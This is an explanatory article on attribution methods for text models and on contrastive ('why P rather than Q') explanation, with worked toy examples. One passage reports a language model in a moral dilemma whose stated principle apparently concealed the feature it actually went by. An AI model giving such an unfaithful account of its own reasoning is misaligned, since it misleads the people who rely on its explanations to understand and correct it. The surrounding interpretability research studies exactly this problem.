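# Feature attribution and contrastive explanation of text models

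## What an attribution explains and what a contrastive question asks

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. For a text model, the parts are words or pieces of words, and readers usually see the numbers as colouring of different strengths over the text. Critics object that the numbers often do not match what the model relied on, that they shift when nothing relevant has changed, and that it is unclear what question they answer. Contrastive explanation is mainly a response to the last objection, and replaces "why did the model give this output?" with "why did the model give this output rather than that one?"

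### How a text model arrives at a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", an example from Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. The model first swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Its layers then update these lists again and again, mixing in information from earlier tokens. At the end, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain, a last matrix (the unembedding matrix) turns the final list into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

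p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The odds between two tokens depend only on the logits of those two tokens. If "barking" has a logit of 6 and "crying" a logit of 4, then "barking" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "crying".

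A text classifier works much the same way until the last step, where it produces a logit for each label instead of each token. There may be only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. A language model selects from tens of thousands of tokens each time it generates one.

An ordinary attribution method needs only the input and one chosen number from the model's output, often the logit or probability of the token the model picked. It returns a score for each input token. The simplest way to compute a score is to delete the token and measure how far the chosen number falls. The full set of scores is called the attribution map, and the output being explained is called the target.

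### Convincing is not the same as accurate

People can judge an attribution map by whether it convinces them, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls plausibility, or by whether it accurately describes the model, which the paper calls faithfulness. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has an example. A language model faced a dilemma in which four men would die if it did nothing and four women would die if it acted. It chose to do nothing, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Most readers would accept that. But the case belongs to a group in which the explanation led every one of the models that used it to forecast the first model's behaviour to forecast wrongly. The stated principle makes no use of the victims'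 sex, the one respect in which the two groups differ, and it is hard not to suspect that sex is what the model went by. (Cases like this are not the norm in that study: on average, the explanations did help prediction.)

That was an explanation in prose, but an attribution map can fail in the same way. If a map highlights the word "dull" in a negative film review, readers will find it convincing whether or not the model used the word. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites findings that people often find a model's account of its own output persuasive even when the output is wrong. It also points out that a wrong output can come with a perfectly faithful explanation, which is what someone looking for the fault would want.

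Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people, but they cannot observe faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how they use proxies instead, each with its own assumptions, and how the proxies' results vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Why P rather than Q?

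Asking whether a map is faithful assumes that it is clear what the map explains. Philosophers noticed decades ago that a why-question with no stated contrast often leaves unclear what needs explaining. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) gives the example of asking why Bob flew to Paris. The question could be why he flew rather than taking the train, why he went to Paris rather than somewhere else, or why Bob went rather than another person, and each has a different answer even though the trip is the same.

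Peter Lipton gives the best-known account of such questions. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. But an event has many causes, and most of them would seem irrelevant to any given questioner. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government for failing to store food. Both are right about the causes. The drought explains why famine struck this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. Researchers who study text models also use "foil" but usually call the fact the "target".

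Lipton drew a rule from cases like this, the Difference Condition, which Lavelle and colleagues quote. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name something that helped to bring P about and that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The rule refers to not-Q, the situation in which Q failed to happen, because Q itself never happened and so has no history. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. P is Smith's paresis, and not-Q is Jones's not having it. Smith's syphilis caused P, and Jones's history contains no corresponding event because Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why he developed it and Jones did not.

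Lipton's condition fits a language model less well than the shared vocabulary suggests. Smith and Jones are two actual people with separate histories. When a model writes "barking" rather than "crying", there is only one input, and every token in it is part of the history of both words. Lipton himself admits that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual instances, and that he has trouble applying it to why mercury rose rather than fell.

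Lipton describes and rejects a rival account by David Lewis that is closer to what one can compute from a model. For Lewis, the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to be among friends was also a cause, but it does not explain the choice, since he had friends in both places. Contrastive attribution, which scores the gap between the target and the foil, treats tokens in much the same way. A token that raises "barking" and "crying" equally gets a score of zero. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would explain nothing. Contrastive scores at least partly avoid this problem because they can be negative. A token that raises the foil more than the target gets a negative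 score, so the Oxford invitation would appear alongside the one from Monash, with the opposite sign.

Lavelle and colleagues discuss "global" contrasts, such as why a flagpole is 12 metres high rather than any other height. Lipton had to amend his rule for these because "not P" covers many foils. When nobody has named a foil for a neural network's output, what an attribution explains depends on an easily overlooked choice between mapping the target's logit and mapping its probability. Suppose a token adds 3 to every logit. It gets a high score in a map of the target's logit, although every probability would be the same without it. In a map of the target's probability its score is zero, because softmax divides by a sum that includes all the rivals.

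Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reran earlier experiments on this point with image classifiers. For most gradient-based methods, attributing the target's probability amounts to taking the target's map and subtracting the maps of all the other classes, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to that class. Altering images along the map of the target's logit raised that logit, while altering them along the weighted map raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy. An attribution of a probability is therefore already a contrast, though with a blend of all the alternatives, and the objection that ordinary attribution has no foil is strictly true only of logits.

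### Do people want a foil?

The claim that people ask contrastive questions is separate from the claim that such questions are clearer. The first claim owes most of its influence in AI to Miller (2017), whose survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* drew on more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. Miller reports as a research finding that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not occur, even when the question doesn't mention that other event. He thought most AI researchers were unaware of this.

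This claim is empirical, and it could be false or hold only for some questions. Miller records one dissent, from Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people often ask plain why-questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. In a pilot for *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021), annotators spontaneously contrasted the two possible answers in 76% of examples from one question set and 64% from another, but each question showed them both answers, which encourages comparison.

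Even if Miller is right, questioners usually leave the foil unstated. Someone once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he famously answered that that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment with 200 people on how listeners infer the foil. One group read short scenarios and picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated more strongly with what a second group, who knew the outcome, thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what a third group expected beforehand (0.58). On the same task, the best of four language models matched people's most common choice in 12 of 15 scenarios, and the worst did so in 5. An attribution method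 does not infer the foil, so someone has to specify it.

### A reason is not a recipe

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model predicted the target rather than the foil on the input as it stands, while a counterfactual edit is a small change to the input that makes the model predict the foil instead. The two are easy to confuse, and Yin and Neubig distinguish them as questions of "why" and "how". If a model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", the reason is plausibly the word "dog", and a counterfactual edit might change "dog" to "baby".

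In that example the two are nearly the same, which is perhaps why people confuse them, but they can differ. If "The dog in this cartoon weeps all day" came before the sentence, a model might well switch to "crying" with the original "dog" still in place. The edit would reveal something true about the model, but not how "dog" had affected the prediction before. Conversely, deleting the token with the highest contrastive score may leave the target as the top prediction, or make some third token the top prediction instead.

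The terminology is confusing. As Paranjape and colleagues note, one can answer "why P rather than Q?" by describing a case in which Q would have held, so an edit can serve as a kind of contrastive explanation. In theories of causation, "counterfactual" instead means the imagined case in which the cause is missing. Miller reserves the word for that case and calls the outcome that did not happen the "foil".

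### Several decisions in one token

With two labels, the foil hardly needs stating, because if a review was classified as positive, the alternative was negative. Language models are harder because a single next-token choice determines part of speech, number, tense and meaning together. Yin and Neubig criticize ordinary attribution for mixing the evidence for all of these in one map.

For the dog sentence, Yin and Neubig explained the output "barking" from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They found that ordinary attribution usually gives the most weight to the token just before the gap, here "from". That token matters a good deal because "barking" is grammatical after "from" and "bark" is not. But "crying" and "walking" are just as grammatical there, so the attribution doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over either of them. When they named "crying" as the foil, "dog"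 came out as evidence for "barking". When they named "walking", the evidence was "stop", which fits "barking" better because barking is more of a nuisance than walking.

Contrastive maps look far more sensible, which makes them more plausible. But naming a foil only makes the question more specific, and the method is no more faithful than before. Suppose a method misjudges what raised the model's scores for "barking" and "crying". If it makes the same error for both words, the error cancels in the subtraction. If the errors differ, the contrast can be further from the truth than either map alone, especially when the real difference between the two words is small.

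The user also still has to choose the foil. "Barking" has tens of thousands of possible foils in the vocabulary, and each has its own map. For the foil "bark", the right answer would be "from", which looked uninformative without a foil.

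## How the standard attribution methods work

The scores for any foil come from a method that researchers first designed to attribute a single number, such as the logit of "barking". Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, and several were first used on image classifiers, but they are still in use. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares attention weights and several gradient methods on the language models Llama 3.1 and Mistral. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with some of the same older methods, but for scoring a model's internal components instead of its input tokens.

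The methods define "contribution" differently, and functions with one or two inputs are enough to show this. In the formulas, f is the number to explain, usually the target's logit or probability.

### Gradients

The embedding of token i, written e(i), has hundreds or thousands of entries. The gradient of f for that token, ∇f(i), is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which f changes as the matching entry of the embedding changes. Software computes the gradients for all tokens at once by working backwards from the output, as it does in training. The whole map therefore needs only one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass, however many tokens there are.

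The gradient norm reduces each token's list to a single number, its length:

score(i) = ‖∇f(i)‖

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses two versions, one that sums the absolute values of the entries and one that takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Neither can be negative, so the map shows which tokens the output is sensitive to, but not whether they raise or lower it.

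Gradient times input restores the sign by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adding up the products:

score(i) = ∇f(i) · e(i)

In a linear model, where f is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient for each input is its weight, so gradient times input is exactly what that input adds to the sum. For a language model, the product is a straight-line approximation, which assumes that f would keep changing at the same rate as the embedding shrank to zero.

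*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this assumption can fail completely, using a network that has one input and computes f(x) = min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. A classifier that is 99.9% sure that a review is negative has much the same problem, since a small change to any one word hardly moves the probability.

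### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to measure the gradient along the whole way to the input and not just at the end. One picks a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the line. Each entry of the embedding then gets the score

score(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) at the point x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

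and the score of a token is the sum over its entries. For min(x, 1) with baseline 0 and input 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, that gives a score of 1, which is the full change in f.

In practice one averages over a limited number of points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five. In the toy example, five points would fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score would be 0.8 instead of 1.

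Developers can detect such errors because the exact Integrated Gradients scores add up to f at the input minus f at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and add more points if it doesn't match. This check only catches errors in the arithmetic, so a method could pass it and still divide the total among the tokens unreasonably.

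Completeness also holds for any baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. They concede that this isn't a valid input to a text model, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit an unimportant word has an embedding of zero. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-text token instead. Suppose the logit of "barking" is 6 on the real sentence, −1 on all-zero embeddings and 2 on end-of-text tokens. The scores then add up to 7 with the zero baseline and 4 with the end-of-text baseline, and no fact about the model makes either total the correct one.

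A baseline provides a contrast between two inputs. The map explains why f is as high as it is on this input rather than on the baseline. The two inputs are separate cases with their own histories, like Jones and Smith in Lipton's example. But the baseline doesn't specify which other output the target is compared with.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms. They had turned to axioms because every experimental test they could think of mixed up faults of the attribution method with faults of the model and oddities of the altered inputs. One axiom, sensitivity, says that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and f differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate it, as min(x, 1) shows. Another, implementation invariance, says that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. A third is linearity: if f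 is a weighted sum of two functions, its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps. (Linearity and completeness are also the premises of a 2024 impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.)

Integrated Gradients has been proved unique only among methods that follow one path from baseline to input. Within that class, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof and later ones like it all fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues mention another method that satisfies all their axioms, the Shapley value, which averages over many paths.

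### Deleting tokens and sharing the credit

Researchers call the simple deletion method erasure. Some versions set the token's embedding to zero instead of removing it, but the score is always the fall in f:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Occlusion takes one forward pass per token, plus one for the intact text, and needs no access to the model's internals. It also gives a nonzero attribution for f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, because f(2) − f(0) = 1.

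Erasure underrates tokens that can stand in for each other. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word would be enough to make the classifier answer "negative". A simple model of this is f = max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Erasing a leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, and so does erasing b. Both words therefore get a score of 0, even though the verdict would not be negative without them. When the output requires both words, as in f = min(a, b), each word gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

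Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for text. It starts with every token masked, reveals the tokens one at a time in a random order, and credits each token with the change in f when it appears. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For max(a, b), whichever of a and b comes first raises f from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 on average over the two orders.

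One can also write the Shapley value as a sum over subsets, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, do:

φ(i) = (1/N) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

Here N is the number of tokens, v(S) is the value of f when only the tokens in S are visible, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out token i. The divisor is the number of such subsets of the same size as S. Shapley values are complete, with the fully masked text as the baseline.

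Shapley values seem fairer than erasure scores, but they can be identical for functions that erasure distinguishes. For two words with a = b = 1, the functions max(a, b), min(a, b) and (a + b)/2 all give Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5, so a reader cannot tell whether either word would have been enough, both were needed, or each contributed half. The erasure scores are 0 and 0 for max, 1 and 1 for min, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the average.

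Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, and a baseline of zero for both inputs. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, b is always three times as large as a, so a alone determines the output and Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to a. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are changed from zero. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". This seems right, and if the choice is subjective for a function this simple, we should not expect a single correct attribution map for a language model.

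Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because a text of N tokens has 2^N subsets, about a million for 20 tokens. Sampling random orders of the tokens avoids running every subset, but each order still takes about one forward pass per token. Enouen and colleagues cut the time for long documents from hours to minutes, partly by scoring whole documents first, then only the sentences in the high-scoring documents, and then only the words in the high-scoring sentences. Most of the subsets are also fragments unlike any text the model saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that this might distort the scores.

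Surrogate models take a different route to similar numbers. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. In the usual case this is a linear model that predicts f from which tokens are present, and its weights serve as the scores. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) does the same with a particular choice of weights for the copies. It looks for the scores φ that minimize

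Σ π(z) × [f(z) − φ · z]²

where z is a list of ones and zeros that records which tokens a copy keeps, and π(z) is the weight of that copy. Lundberg and Lee chose π so that, given all possible copies, the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values.

For max(a, b), KernelSHAP requires the linear model to match the real output on the empty text and the full text, so the two scores must add up to 1. The real output is also 1 on each copy with a single word. The best fit gives each word a score of 0.5, so the linear model predicts 0.5 for both of those copies. No choice of scores would fit all four texts, because a sum of separate contributions cannot equal 1 whenever at least one word is present and 0 otherwise. The explanation is accurate about the linear surrogate, but it is accurate about the model only as far as the surrogate resembles it.

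Researchers still include KernelSHAP in comparisons on small language models, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did with the two-billion-parameter Gemma. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) ran it only on image models because it required too much computation on larger language models.

### The dispute over attention

Language models already compute something that looks like an attribution map. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from the tokens so far. For the position it is working on, a head gives every available token j a weight a(j), and the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output of the head is the weighted sum

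Σ a(j) × v(j)

where v(j) is a vector computed from token j. Anyone who wants to display the weights can do so at no extra cost, and in the 2010s many researchers presented them as a picture of what the model found important.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models for classifying text, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results concern BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with a layer of attention on top. They first compared attention weights with gradient scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.4 for short film reviews and only about 0.1 for sorting posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Correlations with erasure were similarly weak. With a simpler network that processes each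 word separately before attention, the correlations with gradients were mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. This difference makes sense because in a BiLSTM, the vector at the position of "waste" already contains information from the words around it, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would leave the output unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that it is misleading to present the highlighted word as responsible for a prediction, since quite different weights can produce the same prediction.

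In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, including one that trains a whole model to imitate another's predictions with different attention weights, and one that freezes attention weights and supplies them to a simpler network. The imitating model's weights did poorly in the simpler network even where that model had reproduced the original predictions, so the original weights carried information about the task that the imitating model's weights lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the earlier experiments had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

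The two results are compatible. Attention weights can carry useful information even when other weights fit the prediction too, but this doesn't make them an accurate measure of each token's contribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raised what is probably the best practical objection, that there is little reason to prefer attention when other methods are designed specifically to score input tokens faithfully. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon", and researchers seem to have moved on without resolving it. Huang and Chan include raw attention as a baseline and note that it is not always faithful.

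Raw attention has two shortcomings under any definition of explanation. First, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, an attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a tiny vector may contribute almost nothing. Second, raw attention can't show what favoured one word over another. After "Can you stop the dog from", the model computes one set of attention weights and reads the logits of "barking" and "crying" off the same final vector, so the attention map is the same for both words.

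Newer methods combine attention with other quantities. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM multiplies a softened version of each attention weight by the token's vector and by the gradient of the target's logit, then sets negative results to zero. The vector adds information about its size, which the attention weight leaves out, and the gradient ties the score to a particular output.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

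Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues, works backwards from the output as gradient methods do, but it computes shares of the output instead of rates of change. It starts with the target's logit and divides it among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and so on down to the embeddings. The shares in every layer should add up to the same total, a principle called conservation.

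For a neuron j that computes a weighted sum z(j) of its inputs x(i), with weights w(j,i), the basic rule is

R(i) = Σ R(j) × w(j,i) × x(i) / (z(j) + ε)

where R stands for relevance, the sum runs over all the neurons that x(i) feeds into, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take a neuron that computes 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 2. Its value is 5, of which a supplied 3 and b supplied 2. If the neuron has a relevance of 10, then a receives 6 and b receives 4.

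Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that are not weighted sums, and early adaptations of LRP handled these operations badly. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied the rules only within the attention blocks, not in the blocks between them. Achtibat and colleagues report that other versions were numerically unstable or broke conservation.

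Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which has a separate rule for each operation that is hard to assign relevance through. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a vector, each gets half the relevance. This matches the Shapley value, since the product is zero if either factor is zero. Normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, pass relevance through unchanged, because a linear approximation would lose about 99% of it. For the softmax inside attention, they use a linear approximation and accept that some relevance is lost. Softmax spreads its output evenly even when all its inputs are zero, and they argue that no input should get credit for that part.

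The resulting method is close to gradient times input with altered rules for the backward pass, and it needs only slightly more compute. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while erasure takes one forward pass per token. Achtibat and colleagues' software library, LXT, supports Llama and other models.

LRP also assigns relevance to every neuron between input and output, so some of its maps can be tested by changing neurons inside the model. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible. One stood out, and it also responded to other texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued a near-identical prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This is good evidence that the two neurons matter, though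 the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the method.

LRP depends on rules that people chose. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it violates implementation invariance, and give two small networks that compute the same function but get different LRP scores. This is a defect if the explanation should describe how the output depends on the input. If it should describe how the model arrived at the output, different maps might be appropriate for networks that compute it differently, but nothing guarantees that the differences between LRP maps reflect the differences in computation. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) also found that the existing versions for transformers did not in fact satisfy conservation, because they ignored how the model encodes the positions of tokens.

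### Explaining a long answer

A chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each a prediction with its own map, and may draw on documents thousands of tokens long. Users mostly want something coarser, such as which sentence of a document a statement came from. The simplest approach is to compute a map for every token of the statement and add up the scores.

Erasure has an extra problem here because a language model that has learned to continue normal text may react to the gap itself. ReAGent, a 2024 method by Zhao and Shan, replaces words instead of removing them. According to Walker and Ewetz, the replacements come from RoBERTa, a smaller language model that predicts missing words from their context. This keeps the text fluent but requires running a second model.

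However, the score from a fluent replacement depends on the word chosen, because it measures the difference between that word and the original rather than the effect of removing the original. In "Can you stop the dog from", changing "dog" to "puppy" should hardly affect the logit of "barking", so "dog" would look unimportant. Changing it to "baby" should lower the logit a great deal, and "dog" would then look decisive.

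ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a surrogate model like LIME, but it scores sentences instead of words. It splits the supplied documents into sentences, leaves out random subsets of them, and records how probable the original response remains. It then fits a linear model whose weights are the sentences' scores. The amount of computation depends on the number of subsets sampled, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens, but too few samples give poor results. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama 3 look up one value in a long list of random pairs, ContextCite identified the source 82.8% of the time with 8 samples and every time with 64. A linear model of sentences still handles redundancy poorly, because if two documents state the same fact, leaving out one of them barely changes the response's probability.

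Xiao and colleagues designed TokenShapley to score individual tokens, so that a reader could check a single number or name in a response. Computing exact Shapley values for a language model is infeasible at that scale, so TokenShapley computes them for a nearest-neighbour model that stands in for it. For every token in the documents, the method stores a numerical summary of the words leading up to it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored summaries most similar to the words before that token, then predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed them. Exact Shapley values are fast to calculate for this kind of vote. On a set of questions whose answers people had labelled with their source passages, TokenShapley picked the right passage for 92.5% of examples with Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors.

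The fairness of the Shapley value applies only to the vote. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, a token in the documents can get a positive score only if it matches the token in the response exactly. If a document says "four" and the model writes "4", "four" cannot receive credit, however much the model relied on it. TokenShapley is good at finding where a copied word appears, which is useful for checking facts, but it is much less clear that it explains the language model. ContextCite, which does query the model, did better than TokenShapley when Xiao and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentences from news articles and measured how much less probable the summary became.

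The methods so far credit the prompt directly and ignore what the model has itself written in between. When a model solves a problem in steps, the final answer may depend mostly on an intermediate result, which in turn depends on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz built CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to follow that chain. It works on top of any ordinary attribution method:

1. For each generated token, score all the tokens before it, including those the model generated.
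2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they sum to 1.
3. Pass each generated token's share back to the tokens that influenced it, until everything has reached the prompt.

If A is the table of scaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the third step amounts to computing A(I − A)⁻¹, which adds up the influence along every possible chain.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes an intermediate step followed by an answer. The step's attribution is 0.8 to P1 and 0.2 to P2. The answer's attribution is 0.1 to P1, 0.3 to P2 and 0.6 to the step. If we count only direct influence on the answer, P2 matters three times as much as P1. If we also count influence through the step, P1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and P2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so P1 matters more.

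Walker and Ewetz tried CAGE with five underlying methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models. Their best-known figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from arithmetic word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this in 17 of 20 comparisons, by as much as 134%. Most of the gain came with ReAGent and simple erasure. With Integrated Gradients, the scores rose modestly on two of the four models and fell slightly on the other two. The measure is based on the assumption that a model relies about equally on every sentence it needs, which may not be true. On tests that delete the top-scoring sentences, the average gains were 11% and 16%.

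Multiplying influences along a chain assumes that whatever shaped an intermediate step also shaped the part of it that mattered later. Suppose the step ends in "12". One sentence in the prompt may have made the model write a number there, and another may have made that number 12. If the answer depends only on the value, multiplying still credits the first sentence. This is the same problem of one token combining several decisions, but here the error carries forward from step to step.

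CAGE deliberately discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them made the totals unstable, with influences that changed sign and cancelled out. But a negative score marks evidence against an output. In a contrastive map, negative scores mark the tokens that favour the foil, and CAGE would erase them at the first step.

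## How attribution is made contrastive

Gradients, erasure, Shapley values and LRP all explain a single number, usually the target's logit. To make any of them contrastive, one keeps the method and changes the number. If T is the target's logit and F is the foil's, the number to explain becomes

f = T − F

Yin and Neubig worked this out for three methods. The contrastive gradient norm is

score(i) = ‖∇T(i) − ∇F(i)‖

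where they measure length by adding up the absolute values of the entries. Contrastive gradient times input is

score(i) = (∇T(i) − ∇F(i)) · e(i)

and contrastive erasure is

score(i) = [T(x) − T(x without token i)] − [F(x) − F(x without token i)]

The erasure score measures how much removing token i reduces the target's lead over the foil. As in the ordinary versions, only the last two scores have a sign, so a token with a high norm may favour either the target or the foil.

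LRP needs the same change. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, start the backward pass from the difference between the two logits. Both logits come from the same final vector h, so the difference is

T − F = h · (w(target) − w(foil))

where w(target) and w(foil) are the two words' columns in the unembedding matrix. LRP first divides this difference among the entries of h. An entry gets nothing if the two columns give it the same weight. The rules for passing relevance from there back to the tokens don't change.

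Researchers had already tried contrastive attribution on images. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used a picture of a zebra and an elephant. Plain LRP produced the same map for both animals, while the contrastive versions highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". According to the paper, contrastive maps always differ between classes but don't always make sense to a person.

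Adding a foil takes little extra computation. Gradient methods and LRP need one more backward pass for each foil. Erasure needs no further runs, because every run of a language model returns logits for the whole vocabulary. Yin and Neubig left erasure out of an analysis with 10,000 foils because of the computation it requires, but with that many foils it should require less than gradient methods.

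### The dog sentence as a sum

A made-up linear model shows what the subtraction does. In this model, the words "stop", "dog" and "from" in "Can you stop the dog from" each add a fixed amount to the logit of each possible next word, and the other words add nothing.

| | stop | dog | from | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| crying | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| walking | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
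| barking rather than crying | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| barking rather than walking | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The ordinary attribution map for "barking" ranks "from" first, with twice the score of "dog". But "from" adds 4 to each of "barking", "crying" and "walking", so it cancels when "barking" is contrasted with either of the other two. Only "dog" is left in the contrast with "crying". "Stop" matters most in the contrast with "walking", because it raises "barking" and lowers "walking".

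Wang and Wang (2022) show in *Why Not Other Classes?*, whose experiments Eriksson and colleagues reran, that the size of the cancelled score is arbitrary for linear classifiers in general. One can give a feature any ordinary score by adding the same amount to its weight for every class, without changing the predictions or the contrastive scores.

A contrastive score of zero for "from" means only that the token doesn't distinguish between "barking" and "crying". It may still have been important, because without it the model might have predicted neither word.

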